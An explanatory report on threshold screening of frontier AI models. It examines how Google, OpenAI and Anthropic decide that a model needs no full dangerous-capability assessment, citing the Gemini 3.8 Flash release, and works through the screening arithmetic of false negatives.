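# Threshold screening of frontier AI models and the review of developers' findings that no full safety assessment is needed

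## What does a threshold screen decide, and what follows from a "no"?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The thorough version of this testing, called a full assessment, involves expert testers, an analysis of how an attacker might use the model, and a written judgement of the risk. Many models never get a full assessment. A threshold screen is the short test that determines whether a model must have one, and the developer usually runs it. A "no" is called a negative determination, and the inquiry tends to stop there.

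On 2 September 2026 Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest of its small, fast and cheap models, three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had fully assessed 3.7 Flash in August. This time it compared the new model with the old one. Its model card for the release, a short public document titled *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), reports no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the risk domains that the company tracks. Given the results for 3.7 Flash, the laboratory was confident that 3.8 Flash was also unlikely to have reached a dangerous level.

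The August card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), shows the kind of testing that the comparison replaced. Experts sought the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons in two scenarios, and some obtained accurate, usable information for every step of both. The laboratory concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, a score set below the danger level to give early warning. It judged that the model had not reached the danger level itself, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model to certain details. In cybersecurity, 3.7 Flash also reached the alert threshold but not the danger level. Other tests measured how far the model could sway people in conversation and whether it could get around the restrictions of a test environment. The laboratory published its findings for each domain, along with a separate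 report.

For 3.8 Flash, it reported no new expert testing in these domains, published no scores or report, and referred readers to the August card. Specialist teams did test the new model for child safety and content policy violations, which fall outside these domains. An outsider who doubts the determination therefore has no supporting evidence to check, only the stated conclusion.

Readers have some reason to want to check the determination. In its launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google advertised "significant improvements" over 3.7 Flash and credited them partly to rigorous training in cybersecurity, one of the two domains in which 3.7 Flash had already reached an alert threshold. Google had reported a score of 65.3% for 3.7 Flash on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, and Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reported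 about 74% for its successor. The score on HLE-Verified, a set of expert questions from many fields, rose only from 53.6% to 54.9%. This evidence does not show that the determination was wrong, because better programming need not mean better hacking, and Google DeepMind may have run cyber tests that it did not publish. Readers cannot tell from the published material whether the determination was right.

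### Models, evaluations, frameworks and compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the leading edge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, defines it as a model that outperforms all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). This comparison excludes newer models, so a model can qualify even if it ranks tenth on a closely watched performance index, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in the week of its release.

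A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in some domain. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes current practice as ranging from benchmarks, which need the fewest resources, to red teaming and uplift studies, which need the most. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can score. In red teaming, experts play the attacker, and in uplift studies, novices attempt a task with and without the model. Results depend heavily on elicitation, testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training.

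A safety framework is a developer's published plan for this work. It names the abilities that worry the company and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts. Most frameworks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

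Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need roughly 53,000 such chips running for a week at that speed.

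### Three decisions that can end in "no"

The coverage decision determines whether a law or framework applies to a model. For example, a developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP can conclude that California's frontier AI law, which starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, does not apply to that model. A "no" removes the developer's duty under the law or framework, often before anyone has tested whether the model is dangerous.

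The reassessment decision is whether a new version differs enough from an assessed model to need its own full assessment. Google DeepMind's finding on 3.8 Flash is an example. The baseline model, meaning the earlier model against which the developer measures the gain, was 3.7 Flash. Such a comparison is stronger evidence when the new model is the weaker of the two. In the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Google relied on results for the larger Gemini 3 Pro because the Flash model was less capable. If the stronger model fell short of every threshold, the weaker one very probably does too, as long as it is weaker in the risk domains and not merely on average. Because 3.8 Flash is stronger than its baseline, the argument depends on how large the gain is and how far below the thresholds the baseline model was.

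The capability decision is about whether a model that testers have evaluated has reached a capability threshold. In August, Google DeepMind decided that 3.7 Flash had not, in CBRN or in any other domain. This "no" can follow a full assessment, whose results can then be debated. It can also become the basis for a decision about another model. The September determination on 3.8 Flash relies on the August determination on 3.7 Flash, so if the August judgement was mistaken, the September one contains the same mistake, however careful the comparison was.

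### Why developers screen

The practical case for screening is strong. Google's last two Flash releases, 3.7 and 3.8, came three weeks apart, so a two-week assessment would have filled most of the interval between them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can finish a comparison based mostly on automated benchmarks within days. Testing whether a model removes a particular obstacle to serious harm takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results look worrying. Simulating a whole attack with human participants is very demanding, and the Forum doubts that it is feasible, or even informative, for every model.

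Developers also have more to screen than releases. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company runs its comparisons on various checkpoints (saved copies of a model) after completing a round of post-training, the further training that follows the large initial run. If weapons experts had to assess every checkpoint, they would spend much of their time confirming that little had changed and have less time for a version that had changed a lot.

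That argument depends on most versions changing little, and the Flash line moderately supports this assumption. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 52 and 3.7 Flash scored 56. The newest model, 3.8 Flash, scored 59, according to the firm's *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Each gain is modest, but they total seven points in about six weeks. A developer that compared each version only with the one just before it could let a long series of small gains pass without a full assessment. Google's framework guards against this by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full assessment.

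### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the case for screening at the coverage stage. They wanted a measure that regulators could apply early and cheaply, and settled on training compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the model's design and the amount of data, and a company that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing the model's inner workings. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that cuts it to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model, whereas a developer might be able to lower a benchmark score and lose very little. Because compute costs money, the threshold also spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing alone costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for one of 10²⁶.

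Compute tracks risk poorly. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, the measure of its prediction error; lower loss tends to bring more capability; and more capability tends to bring more risk. These relationships are loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They infer that crossing a compute threshold should trigger only light duties. The developer should have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the evaluation should then determine which safeguards the model needs. They would allow a few precautionary safeguards from the start, if the developer may drop them once the evidence shows that they are unnecessary. The EU already uses a similar approach for online platforms. Those with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks of their services.

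This position is from 2024, and one of its premises is now outdated. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial training run. Fine-tuning, the main form of later training they considered, usually took around 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. They accepted that work after pre-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but thought it unlikely that such work would let a model "leapfrog" others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

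Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that improvements came increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, although larger initial runs were still helping. One such technique lets the model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers, which has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Gemini 3.8 Flash seems to have improved in this way. It builds on 3.7 Flash, and Google attributes its gains to further training and extra reasoning steps, saying the model "works harder". The two models may well have the same pre-training compute. California's law counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers some of this later work, but a total of training operations excludes those a model performs while answering a question.

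Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a filter is now weaker, because the compute count leaves out more of what makes a model capable. The same change strengthens their other conclusion, that compute should not determine which safeguards a model needs. They had written that pre-training might become less decisive and that regulators should complement compute with other measures, although they expected the change to be gradual.

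### Two errors and who pays for them

A false negative is a negative determination about a model that did need the full assessment, or that had reached the threshold. A model can need the assessment without having reached the threshold. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash might have needed a fresh assessment and then passed it, in which case skipping it would have been an error that hurt nobody. In a false positive, the screen leads to a full assessment that the model did not need, or the developer treats the model as over a threshold that it has not reached.

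Developers bear most of the burden of false positives. They spend expert time, launch later while competitors ship, and apply safeguards that turn away some legitimate customers, who also lose out. False negatives mainly harm people who had no part in the decision, such as the operator of a hospital network that an attacker breaks into with the model's help. The developer may face lawsuits or lose trust, but only if someone traces the harm back to the model. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that missing a dangerous capability has greater consequences than additional testing, and notes that developers may choose to include more models than necessary for that reason.

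The party that runs the screen saves money with every "no" and bears only part of the consequences of a wrong one. This gives developers a motive to say "no", but does not show that they act on it. A high share of negative determinations would not show it either, because if most versions change little, an impartial screener will also say "no" most of the time. Some conduct suggests otherwise. Bengio and colleagues describe several companies that released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. In such a precautionary positive, the developer treats the model as over the threshold because it cannot show otherwise, and accepts the expense of a possible false positive.

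False positives are also easier to discover than false negatives. When a harmless model crosses a compute threshold, the evaluation that follows can show that it is harmless, and the EU's AI Act lets the developer make that argument to the European Commission. A dangerous model below the threshold does not have to be evaluated. The Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk, but someone has to notice it first. A "no" at reassessment creates a similar problem, because the developer then skips the tests that could have shown the determination was wrong. To find the error, the developer has to go back and look, or an external reviewer has to examine the determination and the evidence behind it.

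## How do AI developers decide that a model needs no full assessment?

Reviewers who want to check a developer's finding that a model needs no full assessment must know the rule the developer applied. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish such a rule in their safety frameworks, and the three are broadly similar. Each company names events that call for close examination, such as the first release of a new model. For other models, it makes a less intensive comparison or runs automated tests, and it brings in experts only if the result seems to warrant it.

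The rules differ in how much they leave to the judgment of the people who apply them. In 2025, Anthropic's rule included a numerical threshold for how large a capability gain had to be to require a full assessment. None of the three companies' current frameworks has such a threshold.

### Google's two conditions

Under version 3.1 of its framework, dated April 2026, Google carries out a full assessment, which it calls a "critical capability assessment", before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Testers work through threats that Google has mapped in advance, give the model suitable tools and extra computing power, and estimate how close it comes to each Critical Capability Level. Version 3.1 also introduced lower Tracked Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to significant but not severe harm.

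A new version of an existing model does not automatically get an assessment. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. This rule makes less sense now than it did when that run determined most of what a model could do. Bengio and colleagues reported that improvements come increasingly from later training, so a developer can add a good deal of ability without creating what Google would count as a new model.

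Google requires another full assessment of a later version only if two conditions hold. The version must have "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", and Google must believe that these changes might "materially undermine the justification" for treating the model's risks as acceptable. A version that is much better at mathematics can therefore go without a full assessment if Google judges that the improvement does not weaken that justification.

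Google measures a model's gain in capability over the last fully assessed checkpoint in what it calls a "material capability change assessment". Staff consider the model's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks. None of these factors is specific to weapons or hacking. Google may also run lighter versions of its threat-specific tests, including automated benchmarks, to judge whether a gain undermines the safety argument. The framework makes these tests optional, so Google can make that judgment by reasoning alone.

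This part of the rule is somewhat circular. Google's glossary gives an example of a gain that would undermine the justification: the new version reaches a Critical Capability Level that its predecessor had not. But the full assessment is meant to find out whether a model has reached such a level, so staff must judge the likely result before deciding whether to run it. That is reasonable if the lighter tests are good enough to rule the level out. If Google skips those tests, the decision rests on general benchmarks and on what staff know about how the company built the model.

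Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if its internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. This exception applies even if the model has reached a threshold. If that threshold is a Critical Capability Level, the finding must include a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The finding relies on few people having access to the model, not on the model being weak, so it does not justify a wider release.

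Google's alert thresholds include a safety margin to allow for progress before the next full assessment. When a model reaches a threshold, Google studies how close the model is to the dangerous level and draws up a response plan, usually centred on stronger safeguards. If Google concludes that the risks are still acceptable and the model is still far from that level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold.

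There is a fair case for raising an alert threshold that models reach while still far from any danger, since it was probably set too low and later models would keep reaching it. But once Google has raised a threshold, a new model can match its predecessor's score without reaching it, and a reader who does not know about the change would take that as good news. Google can also make the threshold stricter if fast progress has made the safety margin too thin. That margin has to cover any progress between full assessments, and the interval grows each time developers decide at reassessment that no full assessment is needed.

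The framework does not name the person or committee that decides whether to reassess a model. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, and an "appropriate governance function" that accepts remaining risk. It also does not commit Google to publishing a change assessment. Google's stated aim of sharing information with governments applies only to models that have reached a Critical Capability Level and pose an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, so it does not cover negative determinations.

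### OpenAI's automated tests

OpenAI can stop assessing a model at either of two points, when it decides that its framework doesn't cover the model or after it runs automated tests on a covered model. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold would open a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

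OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to a new or updated deployment if it has a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the associated risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on how the company's protections limit a given risk. A deployment can therefore fall outside the framework because it is probably too weak, or because OpenAI already has the relevant protections. Existing protections are a good reason not to design new ones but a weaker reason not to test, since a more capable model may put more strain on them.

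The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, so a major new model always enters the process, much as at Google. Its other examples of covered deployments include AI agents that substantially extend the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as the release of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also lists incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". In ambiguous cases, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

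OpenAI writes in a footnote that models derived from one it has already judged to be below High "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. OpenAI may derive a model by distilling the original (training a smaller model to imitate it), quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run) or fine-tuning it. The presumption is sensible for distilled and quantized models, which are usually weaker than the original. It is harder to justify for fine-tuned models, because companies use fine-tuning to add ability.

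The footnote also does not specify where a "reason to believe" would come from. OpenAI commits to running its automated tests on every covered model, but a derived model becomes covered only after someone notices a surprising gain, which is easier to miss if nobody runs the tests.

Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests called Scalable Evaluations on covered models. The tests use proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. The biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. For each evaluation, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold beforehand, which is a score that would suggest the model may have reached the capability threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with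 the best supporting software available. Even so, OpenAI regards the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group decides on the next step. It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it may find that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. Or it can ask for a Deep Dive, which may involve expert red teaming, laboratory studies, outside evaluators or anything else the group requests.

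A Deep Dive is the nearest equivalent to a full assessment in OpenAI's framework, and the Safety Advisory Group does not have to order one, whatever a model scores. OpenAI states that this applies even when automated tests indicate that the model may be nearing a Critical threshold. A new frontier model can therefore go through the whole process without a human expert trying to misuse it.

OpenAI introduced the arrangement because it was releasing models more often. Advances in reasoning let it add capabilities with less training than before, and it wanted tests that could keep pace, with periodic Deep Dives to validate them. It set no timetable for the Deep Dives, which is a gap because a proxy test that no longer tracks the dangerous ability can keep producing low scores until someone compares it with better evidence.

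The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decisions, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI keeps a record of the reports sent to the group and of the group's decision and reasoning. For major deployments, it also publishes what it tested, the results and its reasons for deploying. It makes no similar commitment for a model it considers outside the framework.

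#### The framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal obligations. The new document covers models that meet the definitions in California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, so its scope depends on legal compute thresholds. The scope of the older Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds, so OpenAI can still apply its own tests to a model too small for the laws to cover. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

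The legal framework uses the same automated tests but states more explicitly what they can prove. OpenAI says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that doing well on them does not necessarily mean the model has reached it. It also says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a case from August in which internal tests and expert assessments left the company unable to rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

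OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a covered model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This is probably the most useful record that any of the three companies has committed to keep, because a later reviewer could check whether any of those conditions had occurred.

The legal framework sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. But its upper two capability levels for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons repeat the older High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, so the lower bar seems to change little about which test results would count as dangerous. OpenAI describes no capability levels for harmful manipulation because it thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand.

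### Anthropic's replacement of a number with a schedule

Anthropic's rule of May 2025 was the most exact of those described here. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. It was, if at least one of these statements was true:

- The model was "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which the policy defined as "4x or more in Effective Compute".
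- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

The policy stated that "no further testing is necessary" for a model below this standard. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment, but the policy did not give the officer the power to waive a required one.

Effective compute expresses a new model's performance gain over a baseline model as the increase in the baseline's training compute that would have produced the same gain. Suppose the baseline took 10²⁵ operations to train, and the new model performs as the baseline would have with 4 × 10²⁵. The gain in effective compute is fourfold, even if a better algorithm let Anthropic train the new model with only 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Unlike raw compute, effective compute counts better methods as well as larger training runs.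 But it is harder to measure, and Anthropic called the best way to do so an open research question.

Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, a measure that would have left out much of the later gain from fine-tuning, better prompting and better tools. It had no metric for those gains, so it counted calendar months instead. It estimated that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing about 4.2-fold a year and that algorithms had been improving about 2.8-fold a year, or roughly 12-fold combined. At that rate, effective compute grows fourfold in just under seven months, so the compute and calendar triggers would have been reached at similar intervals.

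The six-month trigger was cruder than the other one but better for outsiders, because it needed no measurement and a developer could not avoid it by releasing many small updates. Google's current framework has no similar trigger. A line of Gemini versions could in principle go years without a full assessment, as long as Google judged that each version was close enough to the baseline or that its gains did not affect Google's safety argument.

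The burden of proof in version 2.2 depended on the stage of assessment. In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to make the case that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. It had to map the likely attacks, test for the necessary skills, and show that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful help from the model. It also had to forecast how much results might improve before the next round. If it could not make this case, it had to treat the model as having passed the threshold. The preliminary assessment had the opposite default, so nobody had to show anything unless a trigger was met or the officer stepped in.

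Under Anthropic's policy, staff wrote a Capability Report after a comprehensive assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy the model. If they chose to deploy, they shared the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on the policy, and the company published a summary. The policy described no such report for a preliminary assessment that found no comprehensive assessment was needed.

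Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite, replaced this system in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly deployed model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports.

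Anthropic still applies a threshold screen to models it releases between reports. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI systems that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings. The comparison includes models analysed in earlier system cards, the documents that accompany major releases. The policy specifies no number or test for "significantly more capable".

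The trigger has thus become vaguer, but a finding that a model needs no full assessment now only postpones the analysis. Under version 2.2, a model below the standard needed no further testing. Under version 3.4, it goes into the next Risk Report, which must set out the evaluations and other evidence for each model it covers.

A model could wait about seven months to be covered in a report, because Anthropic's reports may be six months apart and each may cover its models only up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic may have replaced the model by then. The company also expects to analyse similar models together, so a report may cover a model without new expert testing.

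Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The board and the Trust must also approve it if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Outside reviewers also comment in some cases.

### The screens side by side

| Framework | What leads to closer assessment | What the screen measures | Baseline | Who decides | What the developer records or publishes |
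|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | First external release of a new frontier model; a later version only if its gain is material and could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable | Origin, size, types of input and output, general benchmarks; sometimes light threat-specific tests | Last checkpoint with a full assessment | Internal reviewers, not named | No commitment to publish a negative determination |
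| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A request from the Safety Advisory Group for a Deep Dive | Automated proxy tests on covered models | Indicative thresholds; an earlier model only for updates and derived models | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | Capabilities Report and the group's reasoning; public results for major deployments |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | Fourfold gain in effective compute, six months of later improvements, or the officer's order | Automated tests in risk-relevant domains; calendar time | Last model with a comprehensive assessment | Responsible Scaling Officer can add an assessment; chief executive and officer judge the result | Capability Report, but only after a comprehensive assessment |
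| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Release of a "significantly more capable" model; otherwise the next Risk Report | No stated measure | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has analysed in public | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports | Public Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions |

The companies also look for different dangers. Google has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves out persuasion. Google and OpenAI both have thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic's current list has none, and in 2025 the company listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed study before it could set a threshold. A statement that a model has reached no capability threshold therefore covers different abilities at each company, and readers have to consult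 the developer's framework to learn which ones.

### Why the companies keep room for judgement

Google says that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic has made the fullest case for such analysis, based on its experience. Its first policy, from 2023, specified tests in advance, required a new round of evaluations every three months, and called for a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the danger level.

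After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to these rules. It had finished the latest round three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It had replaced one of the specified autonomy tests with one it thought stronger. In one domain, it had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not predict such margins confidently with its techniques. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

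Anthropic then doubled the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. It also stopped specifying evaluations in advance. It argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

A good argument against fixing the content of a full assessment years ahead is that a set of biology questions from 2023 may reveal little about a model from 2026. Some thresholds are also hard to define precisely. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

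The argument is weaker against a fixed trigger. A trigger only prompts a closer look, so it does not need to measure danger accurately. Heim and Koessler gave compute this same limited role. When three months proved too short, Anthropic chose a longer but still definite interval. Its current policy also keeps a definite schedule for Risk Reports, which suggests that fixed dates and flexible tests can coexist.

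Flexibility also makes a company's conduct harder to judge. Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. AI Lab Watch's commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified". It objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not state how much assurance OpenAI requires, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The same objection applies to the screen, because OpenAI's framework does not state the indicative thresholds or explain how likely a "plausible chance" is.

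Gemini 3.8 Flash suggests that an outsider could not always predict a developer's decision from these texts. It scored about nine points higher on long programming tasks than 3.7 Flash, the fully assessed model released three weeks earlier. Under Google's rule, the decision depends on whether nine points is "material" and on what Google believes about its own safety argument, so a careful reader could defend either result. If OpenAI had released the model and classed it as a frontier model, it would have had to run automated tests. If it had classed the model as an incremental update, the decision would have depended on whether its staff considered the gain unexpectedly significant.

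Anthropic's 2025 rule would have done better. The six-month period would not have run out, so the only question would have been whether the gain in effective compute was fourfold. That question has a definite answer, although only the developer would have had the data to answer it. Under Anthropic's present rule, a reader could not predict whether a separate analysis would accompany the release, but could expect the next Risk Report to cover the model if it was still available. If no report appeared within six months, anyone could see that the company had missed its deadline, but only someone with access to the test results could detect a misjudgment about "material" or "significantly more capable".

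## How can a negative finding be wrong when everyone is honest?

A developer can follow its framework exactly, test in good faith and still clear a model that has reached a capability threshold. Medical screening tests have the same problem: they miss some patients who have a disease and give positive results for some who do not. Almost the same arithmetic applies to threshold screens. It gives the chance that an honest negative finding is wrong, and it shows why a developer may be unable to work out that chance from its own records.

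### The chance that a cleared model is over the threshold

The calculation uses three numbers. Sensitivity (s) is the share of models over the threshold that the screen flags. Specificity (c) is the share of models below the threshold that the screen clears. The prior probability (p) is the chance that a model is over the threshold before anyone screens it.

Wrong negatives, meaning models over the threshold that get a "no", make up p(1 − s) of all screened models. Correct negatives make up (1 − p)c. Dividing the wrong negatives by all negatives gives the chance that a cleared model is over the threshold:

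p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

If a screen with s = 0.8 and c = 0.9 is applied to 1,000 models, 50 of which (5%) are over the threshold, it flags 40 of those 50 and misses 10. It clears 855 of the other 950, so 10 of its 865 negatives, about 1.2%, are wrong. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real AI screen. With the same screen and higher priors, the results per 1,000 models are as follows.

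| Prior probability | Models over the threshold | Missed by the screen | All negatives | Share of negatives that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 760 | 5.3% |
| 40% | 400 | 80 | 620 | 12.9% |

The screen is equally good in all three rows, but a "no" in the last row is about eleven times as likely to be wrong as one in the first. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* (Gass, 2020) describes the same effect in tests for tropical diseases. When an infection is rare, a negative result is almost certainly right, even if the test catches only about 80% of cases.

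When few models need a full assessment, even a poor screen can look accurate. If 5% of models need one, a screen that cleared every model without examining any would be right 95% of the time. A long run of correct negative findings may therefore be due more to weak models than to a good screen.

Using a single value for s is also a simplification. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, a theoretical paper from 2024, treats the detection rate as a function of the level of danger that testers look for. A screen will probably catch a model far above a threshold more often than one just above it. If so, most missed models are only slightly above the threshold, which is somewhat reassuring, but they still need the stronger safeguards.

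### Why most results are negative anyway

At a prior of 5%, the screen in the example returns a "no" for 86.5% of models without anyone biasing the results. A perfect screen would return a "no" more often, for 95% of models, because it would raise no false alarms.

The share of negatives is also a poor way to detect bias. Suppose a screener biased towards "no" flagged only 40% of the models over the threshold, where a neutral one would flag 80%. The share of negatives would rise from 86.5% to 88.5%, which few observers would notice, but the number of missed models would triple, from 10 to 30 per 1,000. Detecting the bias requires finding out which negatives were wrong.

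### A rising prior

The prior for a given threshold goes up as models improve, and OpenAI's determinations give a rough idea of how fast. In April 2025 OpenAI found that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach the High threshold in any of its three tracked categories. By July 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry. A month later OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

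These decisions suggest that the prior probability of a new OpenAI model reaching the High threshold in these two domains was much higher in mid-2026 than in early 2025. They do not measure p directly, because a developer may treat a model as High as a precaution. If the tests' error rates had stayed the same, a "no" would have become much less reliable.

The problem is worst while models are approaching a threshold. Once a company applies High safeguards to every new model by default, it no longer needs a screen for High. Its attention then moves to Critical, where the prior probability that a model has reached the threshold also starts low and rises.

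The prior also differs between models released at the same time. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded a model that had already reached alert thresholds for CBRN and cybersecurity, so a reasonable prior for it in those domains would be higher than for the successor of a model that had scored far below those thresholds.

### A later stage cannot recover what the first one drops

Developers sometimes defend a light screen by pointing to the rigorous assessment that follows, but that assessment covers only the models that the screen flags. If the screen has a sensitivity of 0.8, one in five of the models over the threshold never reaches the experts.

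When a second test examines only the positives from a first, the sensitivity of the whole process is the product of the two sensitivities. Gass gives the example of a first test that catches 95% of cases and a second that catches 80%. Together they catch 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%, fewer than either alone. Specificity rises from 85% for the first test to 99.85% for the pair, so there are almost no false alarms. The formula holds only if the two tests err independently. If both tend to miss the same cases, the combined sensitivity will be somewhat higher than the product, but it can never exceed that of the first test.

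Real screening programmes show the same trade-off. *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection in High-Risk Populations* reports that running a second cancer test on people whom the first had flagged raised specificity from 91.0% to 99.3% but lowered sensitivity from 49.9% to 39.9%.

Gass explains that medicine usually runs a highly sensitive test first and then a highly specific one, which can be slower and more expensive because fewer people need it. By that logic, an AI screen should flag models readily. At a prior of 5%, a screen with s = 0.95 and c = 0.7 would miss between two and three models per 1,000, compared with 10 in the earlier example. It would also send about 330 models for full assessment, up from 135. That would be a heavy burden for a company that releases a new version every few weeks, and it is the legitimate argument for a less sensitive screen.

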